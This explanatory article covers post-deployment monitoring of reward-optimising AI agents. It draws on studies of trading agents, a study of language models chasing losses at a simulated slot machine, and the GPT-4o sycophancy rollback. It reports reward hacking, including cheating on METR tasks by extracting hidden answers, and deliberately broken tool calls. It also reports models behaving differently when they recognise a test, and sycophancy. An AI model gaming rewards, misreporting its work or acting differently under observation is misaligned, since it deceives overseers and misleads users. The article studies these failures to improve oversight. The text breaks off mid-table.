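# Monitoring the behaviour of reward-optimising AI agents after deployment

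## What it means to monitor an agent that optimises a reward

Monitoring a deployed AI agent means measuring what it does once it has started real work. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions, such as tool calls, bets or orders, towards a goal. For many agents, the goal is to increase a number. Suppose a firm gives an agent a trading account and tells it to maximise returns. After a few losses, the agent begins to put a larger share of the remaining money into each order. The servers still respond on time, memory use is steady and no request returns an error, so these measurements don't reveal the change in the agent's behaviour.

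*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) measured a simple form of this in six language models playing a simulated slot machine. After one loss, models that could choose their own bet increased it as a share of their balance by an average of 58 per cent. When the bet was fixed, that share rose by 10 per cent, only because the balance was smaller.

Not all deployed trading agents take more risk after losses. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, studied four cryptocurrency agents that their own company runs. They found that declared risk stayed stable after losses across 2,627 closed positions, most of them simulated against live prices. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, found that leverage (the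 size of a position relative to the money behind it) followed the risk setting each user chose, and that recent profit and loss had no comparable effect. Their agents had a different fault, which an operator watching only for loss chasing would have missed. Median leverage was five times in both calm and volatile markets, and the share of positions ending in forced liquidation rose from 0.7 per cent in the calmest sixth of cases to 4.3 per cent in the most volatile sixth.

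The servers would look healthy in all these cases because the failures may not produce an error code. A conventional web service usually returns one when it fails, but Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* that agents often fail without one. An agent may pick an irrelevant tool, call the same tools in a loop, or return a fluent answer that omits what the user asked for. Each step completes without an error, just as an exchange accepts an order of twice the usual size like any other. *MI9* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents while they run, therefore calls for anomaly indicators suited to the agent's goals and actions instead of low-level infrastructure metrics.

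### Policy, reward, independent outcome and trace

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen so far. For an agent built on a language model, the policy π(a | x, h; θ) gives the probability of each action a, given the instructions x, the history h of earlier actions and their results, and the model's weights θ, which are the numbers set during training.

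The reward is the number that the agent tries to raise or the stated objective that it tries to meet, because of its training or its instructions. The instruction "maximise returns" counts as a reward in this sense even if nobody uses a score to update the agent's weights.

An independent outcome is a measure that reflects what the operator wants but that the agent is not optimising. For example, a trading agent rewarded for realised profit, the profit on positions it has already closed, can increase its reward by selling profitable positions and keeping losing ones open. The operator can check for this using the broker's valuation of the whole account, which includes open positions. But account value stops being independent if the operator responds by adding it to the agent's instructions. It then becomes a second reward, and the operator needs a new check.

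A trace records the inputs, actions, results, rewards and costs of one agent session in order. Engineers already collect traces for debugging, but these don't always contain what monitoring requires. Pathak and colleagues extract sixteen features from their traces, covering token use, delays, the path through the tools, the prompts and the model version. None of these features is a reward or the size of a stake, so someone monitoring a trading agent would have to add both.

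### Three ways a deployed agent optimises

Some agents have an objective only in their instructions and adapt to it within a session, as the history h grows and the weights θ stay fixed. In the agents that Naja and colleagues describe, a prompt sets the strategy and the risk rules, a tool can fetch past trades with their profit or loss, and the prompt includes an instruction to use that record. Although the company does not update the weights, the model may trade differently after a bad week because the record has changed.

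This kind of adaptation is enough for reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *COBALT* (2026), a study of code-writing models, uses the term "in-context reward hacking" for reward hacking that happens without a change to the model's weights. In its experiments, models received incorrect test cases as feedback, and even recent models often changed their programs to fit them.

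After release, the operator of such an agent must account for changes to the instructions, the retrieved records, the tools, the quality of the feedback and the system around the agent. For example, between 13 and 25 August 2026, a configuration flag switched off the part of Naja and colleagues' trading engine that executes stop-losses and profit targets. The model did not cause this loss of protection.

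Other agents learned to optimise a reward before release. The developer trained their weights, θ, with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, and then froze them. These agents keep the habits that earned reward in training, even if their deployed instructions don't mention a reward. After release, their inputs change as they encounter new users, new prices or a redesigned screen.

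Barton and colleagues give a measured example of how much surroundings can affect the behaviour of a model with fixed weights. Their agents saw a list of the assets with the largest recent moves, cut off after the top three in each group. Among the gainers, the agents bought assets just inside the cutoff 1.75 times as often as assets just outside it. Barton and colleagues do not attribute this tendency to reinforcement learning, and it may have other causes. Still, a designer who lengthened the list would change what the agents buy without changing the model.

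Many agents combine the two arrangements, because developers commonly train a language model with rewards and operators then give it an objective in a prompt. If such an agent repeatedly behaves badly, the operator may not be able to tell from the trace whether the prompt or the training caused it.

An agent can also keep learning from live feedback, so that θ changes after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding model whose developer, Cursor, turns user responses into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Such an agent can take a different action tomorrow given the same instructions and history. Monitoring usually compares a metric with its baseline, the distribution of that metric during a period judged normal. If a new version ships every five hours, a week-old baseline could be more than thirty versions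 out of date.

*MI9* compares an agent's behaviour only with a baseline for the same goal, so that a legitimate change of task does not set off an alarm. It is harder to interpret a change in behaviour when the goal stays the same. The agent may have found a better method or a loophole, and the comparison flags both. Someone still has to check an independent outcome to tell which it was.

### Compulsive, degenerate and high-variance behaviour

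Compulsive behaviour means persisting or raising the stakes when the expected result is bad and stopping is possible. The term describes actions, and Lee and colleagues likewise say they use "addiction-like" without claiming that a model feels craving or withdrawal. In their slot machine task, for example, the model keeps betting even though every bet loses money on average and it may stop at any time.

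To apply the definition, an observer needs the stake, the balance, proof that the agent could have stopped, and an estimate of the expected result. That estimate is exact for the slot machine but not for a market. Most disputes in trading will be about the estimate, because an agent that doubles its position after a fall in price might be chasing losses or making a planned purchase at a better price. Naja and colleagues' data include the strategy, stop and target that the agent declared when it opened each position. This helps a good deal, because a reviewer can compare the agent's later conduct with what it committed to before the loss.

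Degenerate behaviour is a collapse into a narrow pattern that keeps the reward up or avoids penalties without doing the task. At one stage, Cursor's coding model deliberately emitted broken tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, because the training system discarded those examples without penalising the model. An observer would see invalid calls become more common without a rise in completed tasks.

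A loop is not always degenerate in this sense. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on the reliability of agents in long tasks, uses "meltdown" for a shift from coherent but wrong behaviour to incoherent looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results, and measures it by how varied the tool calls are within a moving window. An agent in meltdown may be receiving no reward, but its tool calls can look much like those of an agent that repeats itself because repetition earns reward. The difference shows in the reward column of the trace.

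High-variance behaviour means results or actions that differ widely between runs, or over time, under similar conditions. *Vending-Bench* (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the test, ran the business well in some runs and failed badly in others. It typically failed after misreading its situation, for instance by believing that an order had already arrived, and then drifting off task into loops or giving up. That model is long out of date, but it is still true that a single result cannot show variance between runs, so the monitor needs repeated runs or a long record.

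One session can show all three. Suppose an operator scores a trading agent on realised profit. The agent loses on two trades and doubles its position after each, although it has no reason to expect a gain and its instructions allow it to stand aside. Later it starts closing tiny winning positions every few minutes, which raises realised profit while a large losing position stays open. Over the afternoon its positions swing between 1 and 40 per cent of the account, although the market has barely changed. The same rows of the trace support all three findings, but an analyst would compute different things from them. For the first, the analyst would compute the stake after each loss; for the second, the repetition and the gap between realised profit and account value; and for the third, the spread of position sizes.

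### Why the reward cannot be the only signal

An alarm that triggers when the reward falls can miss an agent that games the measure, because the reward rises both when the agent succeeds and when it games the measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

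The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, when it discarded the doubtful attempts. All three figures came from the same runs, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Although this was an evaluation, an operator who relies on a score for a deployed agent is in the same position, usually without METR's effort to find the cheating. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks influence how often a model cheats, and an operator may well rewrite both after release.

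A falling reward is also ambiguous. The least successful of Naja and colleagues' agents lost an average of 0.043 per cent per trade, but it kept to its rules about as well as the profitable ones. An alarm based only on profit would have flagged it for misconduct that the trade log does not show.

Tracking an independent outcome alongside the reward catches gaming but not compulsive behaviour. Suppose an agent bets 1 on a fair coin, doubles the bet after every loss, and stops when it wins or has lost six times in a row. It gains 1 with probability 63/64 and loses 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 with probability 1/64. The average gain is zero, and any fee makes it negative. Yet an agent that repeats this ten times has an 85 per cent chance of gaining 1 every time, which raises both its reward and its account balance. The danger is visible only in the bets, from the first loss onward, so a monitor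 has to record actions as well as the reward and the outcome.

Practitioners know the general problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) records that attendees at workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2025 raised both this problem and the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are plentiful. Reliance on server metrics is a fair example of the streetlight effect.

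### How NIST defines and divides the field

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, comes closest to an official vocabulary. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation, in production or application. A pilot with a small real account would qualify. It defines "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, such as tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering. It covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but not broader matters such as economic trends.

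NIST's definition of monitoring is broad enough to cover both a quarterly re-test and a check on every order, but only a check on every order would catch an agent that can empty an account in an afternoon. A reviewer therefore cannot judge whether monitoring is adequate from the fact that it meets the definition.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The right-hand column applies them to reward-optimising agents.

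| Category | NIST's question | Bearing on a reward-optimising agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Central: baselines, drift, reward against independent outcome |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Supplies logs and running costs |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Matters where user reactions serve as the reward |
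| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Includes deceptive behaviour, such as acting differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Central in trading and banking |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Marginal for a single agent |

Most of the work of monitoring a reward-optimising agent falls under the category Rao and colleagues call functionality, which includes the difficulty of detecting drift (a lasting change in the distribution of inputs, actions or outcomes) and of setting baselines and thresholds. Reward hacking is also a failure to work as intended, but an agent that hides it is behaving deceptively, which they put under security. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, so a firm that assigns each category to a separate team should decide in advance which team handles hidden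 reward hacking.

The document is based on a survey of what practitioners and researchers say. The NIST staff began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, then held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. (They give the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) The literature review grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into themes, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

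Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are still at an early stage. Attendees said that it is often unclear what to monitor and how. Both attendees and the literature reported a lack of "ground truth", a reliable record of correct results for judging a system's output. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the document, lists fragmented logging and the difficulty of detecting drift among the main barriers.

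A survey like this can establish that people lack trusted methods, but this one tested no methods and predates most of the 2026 work on agents. Later papers on agents do not contradict it. In November 2025, Pathak and colleagues knew of no public dataset of agent traces for testing detectors, and in March 2026 *Beyond pass@1* presented its measure of meltdown as the first quantitative one.

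## What testing before release leaves for monitoring to find

Before releasing a trading agent, a firm normally runs it on a set of tasks or past prices, scores the results and decides whether that version is fit to use. This one-off evaluation differs from continuous monitoring, which measures the agent's real sessions as they happen.

| | One-off evaluation | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
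| Question | Is this version fit to release? | Is the running agent still behaving acceptably? |
| Data | Tasks, prices or old conversations that the tester chose | Traces of real sessions |
| Control over conditions | High: the tester can repeat a case and change one thing | Low: users and markets set the conditions |
| Correct answers | Often known, because the tester wrote the task | Often late, partial or missing |
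| Cost of an agent's error | Small, if the test environment is sealed off | Real money or harm, from the first error |
| Timing | Before release | From the moment before each action to months afterwards |
| Who acts on the result | The developer, or whoever approves releases | The operator, who can pause the agent, tighten its limits or restore an older version |

### What tests can do that monitoring cannot

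A tester can put a trading agent into conditions that nobody would create on purpose with real money. To find out whether it chases losses, the tester can simulate a 20 per cent fall in prices within an hour, cut off the news feed halfway through, and repeat the episode fifty times. If the agent doubles its positions, the developer can fix or reject it before a customer loses anything. A monitor can observe the agent in these conditions only if they occur in the real market, and may see the problem only once orders have started to go out.

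Tests also allow fair comparisons between models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists comparing models under controlled conditions as one of the main uses of traditional evaluations. For example, the testing company Gray Swan measured reward hacking by many models across the same 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An operator could not make this comparison from its own traces, because they cover only the models it has deployed, and two models that ran in different weeks would have faced different tasks.

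### How many failures a clean test allows

Suppose an agent passes 1,000 tests without a failure. If it fails each test independently with probability p, its chance of passing n tests in total without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.3 per cent.

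If an agent passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. At 100,000 sessions a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. The true rate may well be much lower, but to rule out more than one failure a day at the same confidence level, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

Even the 0.3 per cent bound is optimistic, because real tests are rarely independent. A developer might write 50 scenarios and produce 20 variations of each by changing names and amounts. If the agent always responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, the 1,000 tests provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the bound is about 6 per cent. More often, the results are only partly correlated. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per scenario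 and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 208 independent tests, and the bound is 1.4 per cent, or roughly 1,400 failures a day.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real sessions and that the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles. A daily average doesn't show how failures cluster in live use. A trading agent that fails only in a market crash may go months without a failure and then fail in thousands of sessions on the same afternoon.

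Running more tests before release can reveal rarer failures, but only up to a point. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays recent user conversations with an unreleased model. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing among a million replayed ones, but it would occur about every hundred days in a service with 100,000 conversations a day. Monitoring can cover all those conversations, so the difficulty becomes recognising the failure rather than running enough conversations for it to appear.

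### Changed conditions, feedback and later changes

A test result holds for the conditions tested. Barton and colleagues' trading agents, for example, would have looked much safer if tested only in calm markets.

Replaying real conversations should narrow this gap. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI cut each old conversation after a user's message, had the candidate model write the next reply, and used another model to grade it. They then checked their forecasts by applying the same grader to real traffic after release, which makes this unusually good evidence of how far replay narrows the gap. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

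Some errors were much larger. Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the live one, and much less to changes in what users asked.

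Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no more accurate overall than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. They did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 such categories. The forecasts are still useful for designing monitoring because they give an expected rate for the first days after release, when no live baseline exists.

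Conditions can also keep changing after release. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest differences were between models. Changes in use do not explain all of the variation during deployment, because OpenAI also updated its system prompts (the standing instructions given to the model) in these periods.

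Feedback is harder to test because the agent's actions change what it encounters next. A test on past prices misses this effect, since those prices stay the same whatever the agent orders. In a thinly traded market, a large purchase pushes the price up. The agent may treat the rise as confirmation, buy more, and look successful until it tries to sell.

It is less clear how much feedback matters in conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply at a time, and in preliminary experiments they found no meaningful improvement from simulating several. This is some evidence that short exchanges with users add little to the rates they tracked, but it may not hold for a trading agent, whose own profits and losses feed into its next decision.

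Finally, approval covers a particular combination of model, prompt, tools and limits, and operators keep changing that combination. Testing each change separately is not enough, because changes can interact. Ten optional changes allow 1,024 combinations, and a developer who tests the original and each change alone has tested eleven of them. The switched-off stop-losses in Naja and colleagues' trading engine are a simple case. A test of the model could not have revealed that fault, because it appeared later in the system around the model.

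### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model recognises it and changes its behaviour. Models now often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort complete session records into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the sessions in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The model seemed to rely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A trading test with a round opening balance and an invented company may be just as easy to spot.

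In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) put the same kind of question to twelve models, using 746 records of tests and real use. The chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family. On a 2025 benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' sessions, though the material was different. All these researchers asked the models directly, so their figures measure how well models can tell tests from real use, not how often they think about the question unprompted.

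A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the two abilities vary independently. Studies of whether models do act on the recognition have reached different results.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. This suggests that agents respond to their guess about what the tester wants, and that a test can make an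 agent look more dangerous than it is.

The opposite error also occurs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task that offered a tempting shortcut and added a sentence at the start saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The added sentence also hints at what the test measures, which may explain why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's plain announcement of a test did not.

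peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single task environment. A further observation is more worrying for anyone choosing a model by its test scores. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments built to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

Developers mostly report that test recognition has modest effects on a model's behaviour. Anthropic found hints of it in Claude Opus 4.8, along with a tendency to reason about how answers would be graded, and judged that these affected the model's behaviour only modestly. In the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, while most other results changed little, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi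 in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic said this could have an innocent explanation, because suspecting a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would help in real use too.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to a gap in the more recent figures. Anthropic reported that recognition of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit sessions with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. It gave little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Without that, a reader cannot correct the test results in either direction.

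The practical remedy is to measure the same behaviour in the same way before and after release and compare the rates. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to do this. Monitoring can also look for the reverse mistake, in which a model takes real use for a test. Williams and colleagues found that the model's reasoning treated the exchange as a test of its alignment in 0.018 per cent of the real conversations they examined. At that rate, a service with 100,000 conversations a day would have 18 such cases daily. A trading agent that mistakes a real account for a simulation may accept risks it would otherwise avoid.

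### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Although GPT-4o was working as a chatbot rather than an agent, OpenAI had trained it to increase a reward, and tests before release missed the sycophancy that the reward encouraged.

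OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model handled memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

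OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use suggested that they liked it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update.

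The A/B test failed because clicks had been part of the reward and were then also used to help judge the result. The test involved real people in real use, so unrealistic conditions do not explain the failure. If training teaches a model to attract approval, it should get more approval in the trial whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI lacked an independent measure, such as a rating of whether the model had endorsed a user's bad plan.

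The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

Through monitoring, OpenAI therefore found in about three days a problem that testing had missed, and it took roughly another day or two to undo it. OpenAI's account mentions no metric or threshold that triggered the decision, so the case is better evidence for watching a new release closely than for any particular alarm. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces part of OpenAI's first statement, in which the company also says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted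 for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Those changes would be hard to measure in a brief trial, whatever metrics it used.

### Between the test and full release

An operator can shadow-run an agent between sealed testing and full use. The agent receives live inputs and chooses actions, which the system records but does not carry out. The operator can compare these choices with those the current agent or a human trader makes at the same moment. This exposes the new agent to current conditions without risk to the account.

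Shadow running has a particular weakness as a way to detect compulsive behaviour. An agent can chase losses only if it sees them, and a shadow agent makes no trades, so it has no losses of its own. If the operator shows it the current agent's results, it reacts to another agent's history. The operator can instead simulate the outcome of each order at live prices and show the agent its own simulated balance. This gives the agent its own history, but it assumes that the market would have filled each order at the displayed price, and it ignores the order's effect on that price.

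Agents that use many tools raise a similar problem, because an unreleased agent cannot safely edit real files or send real requests. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another model imitate the tools' responses. They asked a model to pick out the real session from each pair of real and simulated sessions. At first it chose the wrong one 11.6 per cent of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. The experiment covered coding, so a simulated exchange would need its own check.

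In a small-share release, often called a canary release, the agent does real work in a small fraction of sessions. With 1 per cent of 100,000 daily sessions, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent produces about 3 failures a day instead of 300. However, evidence accumulates more slowly. One day without failures covers only 1,000 sessions and supports the same 0.3 per cent bound as before. Ten such days lower the bound to 0.03 per cent, which still allows 30 failures a day at full release. For trading agents, even this bound is optimistic, because all sessions on a given day share one market, and ten calm days provide little evidence about behaviour in a crash.

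Staged limits restrict the size of each loss. An operator might let a trading agent control $1,000 in the first month, $10,000 in the second and $100,000 after that, enforcing each cap outside the agent. Each increase is partly a new test, because the agent's orders may be too small to move the price at one stage but large enough at the next. A cap can also hide the behaviour the operator is looking for. If the agent tries to stake five times the permitted amount and the system reduces the order, the executed trades look normal, so monitoring has to cover attempted orders as well.

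For each stage, the operator should write down in advance what will allow the agent to proceed, what will send it back, and whose concerns can stop it. OpenAI weighed its testers' concerns about GPT-4o against good metrics when the launch decision was already due. It has since said that it will block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B test results look good.

### Turning live failures into tests

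When monitoring finds a failure, the developer can use it to test the next version. This requires a trace complete enough to restore the agent's instructions, history, tool responses and account balance just before the mistake. The developer runs the new version from that point many times, because the same inputs can lead to different actions. Changing the size of the loss or the direction of the market helps show whether the fix works beyond the original case. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

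A collection of old failures can show whether a known fault has returned, but it is a poor guide to how common a fault will be. One of OpenAI's existing test sets consists of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues found that in 7 of 13 cases it correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common, which is about as good as guessing. Replaying an ordinary sample of conversations predicted the change correctly in 12 of the 13. A developer therefore needs a random sample of everyday sessions as well as the failures, and should keep some of the failures out of training and prompt-writing so that a new version cannot pass merely because its developer fitted it to the test.

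## Measuring compulsive behaviour

The slot-machine study by Lee and colleagues is good for testing measures of compulsive behaviour before applying them to markets, because the slot machine's odds are known exactly.

### The slot-machine experiment

The model starts with $100 and decides in each round whether to bet or stop. Each bet has a 30 per cent chance of paying three times the stake, so a dollar bet returns 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 on average, a loss of 10 per cent. Stopping costs nothing, so a model trying to end with as much money as possible should stop before its first bet.

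Every bet was $10 in half of the games, and in the other half the model chose its own bet, from $5 up to its whole balance. Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt by adding any combination of five short passages. These told the model to set itself a target, told it to maximise its reward, hinted at a hidden pattern, stated the payout, and stated the chance of winning. This gives 32 prompts, or 64 conditions with the two kinds of bet. The first version of the paper, from September 2025, covers four models that each played 50 games per condition, for a total of 12,800 games. A later version adds two small open-weight models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

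| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets | Average total staked, variable bets | Average result, variable bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $128 | −$11.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $82 | −$7.41 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $177 | −$27.00 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $483 | −$51.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $570 | −$59.63 |
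| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $182 | −$16.99 |

A model's bankruptcy rate is a poor guide to how much money it loses. Claude-3.5-Haiku went bankrupt less than half as often as Gemini-2.5-Flash but lost almost twice as much on average, because it played about 27 rounds per game, compared with 4 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The expected loss is a tenth of the total staked, however the model divides it into bets. For every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash, the actual average loss was within 15 per cent of the expected loss.

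The comparison between fixed and variable bets is also not entirely fair, because a model that bets $10 at a time must lose at least ten bets to exhaust $100, and most of the models stopped long before that. The later version of the paper addresses this by giving both groups the same maximum bet. With a limit of $70 and all five passages in the prompt, Gemini-2.5-Flash staked an average of $64.50 per round when the game set the bet and went bankrupt in 20 per cent of games. When it chose the bet itself, it staked an average of only $47.90 per round, but it played about twice as many rounds and went bankrupt in 62 per cent of games.

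A further experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B varied how much control the model had over its bets. When the game set the bet at $70, the model went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games. When the model chose one bet at the start and had to keep to it, the rate was 5 per cent. When it could change the bet each round, with the same $70 limit, the rate rose to 85 per cent, even though its average bet was only $30.90. The share of games in which it bet again after its first loss rose from 18 to 45 to 100 per cent across the three conditions. Small bets probably helped it to carry on after a loss because they left it with money to stake. A limit on bet size would not have caught this behaviour, but a monitor that recorded what the model did after its first loss would have.

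Prompt passages telling the model to set its own target or maximise its reward also increased bankruptcy, the number of rounds and the size of the bets, while stating the chance of winning slightly reduced them. A second experiment compared the two instructions in an investment game with a safe exit and three options of increasing risk. Across Claude-3.5-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash, 34.2 per cent of games ended in bankruptcy with neither instruction, 38.5 per cent when the models were told to maximise, 52.8 per cent when they were told to set a target, and 57.2 per cent with both. Averaged over six models, asking for a target raised the bankruptcy rate by 17 percentage points, but nearly all of that increase came from the four closed models.

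### Chasing wins and chasing losses

Loss chasing means raising bets after losing, and win chasing means raising them after winning. In the first version of the study, win chasing was stronger. The rate of bet increases rose from 14.5 per cent after one win to 22.0 per cent after five in a row, but stayed between 7 and 10 per cent after losing streaks. Models kept playing 81 to 89 per cent of the time after wins and 76 to 80 per cent after losses. A monitor that examined only behaviour after losses would have missed the larger effect.

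The later version seems to reverse this result. It measures the bet as a share of the balance, and the average rise of 58 per cent after a loss compares with only 28 per cent after a win. Much of the reversal may come from the change of measure. Write b for the bet, W for the balance before it, and r = b/W for the share. Then

r₂/r₁ = (b₂/b₁) × (W₁/W₂)

The same bet is a larger share of the balance after a loss and a smaller share after a win. If a model starts by betting 10 per cent of its balance, a loss leaves it with 0.9 times its money, so a 58 per cent rise in the share requires only a 42 per cent rise in the bet. A win leaves it with 1.2 times its money, so a 28 per cent rise in the share requires a 54 per cent rise in the bet. In dollars, this model raises its bet more after a win. The averages may not apply to any particular stake, so this example shows only that the two results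 can both be true. Anyone comparing agents should check which measure each figure uses, and a monitor should log both the bet and the balance so that it can compute either measure.

Long losing streaks over-represent the models and prompts most inclined to continue, because a game can reach a fifth loss only if the model kept betting after the fourth. A flat rate across a losing streak therefore does not prove that a typical model is unaffected by losses.

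### The Irrationality Index

The first version of the paper combines three measures into a single score, the Irrationality Index. For a game with n bets, let b(t) be the bet in round t and W(t) the balance just before that bet. Let m be the number of losing bets after which the model bet again.

- Betting aggressiveness: BA = (1/n) Σ min(b(t)/W(t), 1), the average share of the balance staked.
- Loss chasing: LC = (1/m) × the number of those m losses after which the next bet was larger.
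- Extreme betting: EB = (1/n) × the number of bets that staked at least half of the balance.
- The index: I = 0.4 BA + 0.3 LC + 0.3 EB.

Consider a model that bets 10, 20, 35 and 35 dollars and loses every time.

| Round | Balance before | Bet | Share staked | Larger than the previous bet? | At least half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10 | 0.100 | – | no |
| 2 | $90 | $20 | 0.222 | yes | no |
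| 3 | $70 | $35 | 0.500 | yes | yes |
| 4 | $35 | $35 | 1.000 | no | yes |

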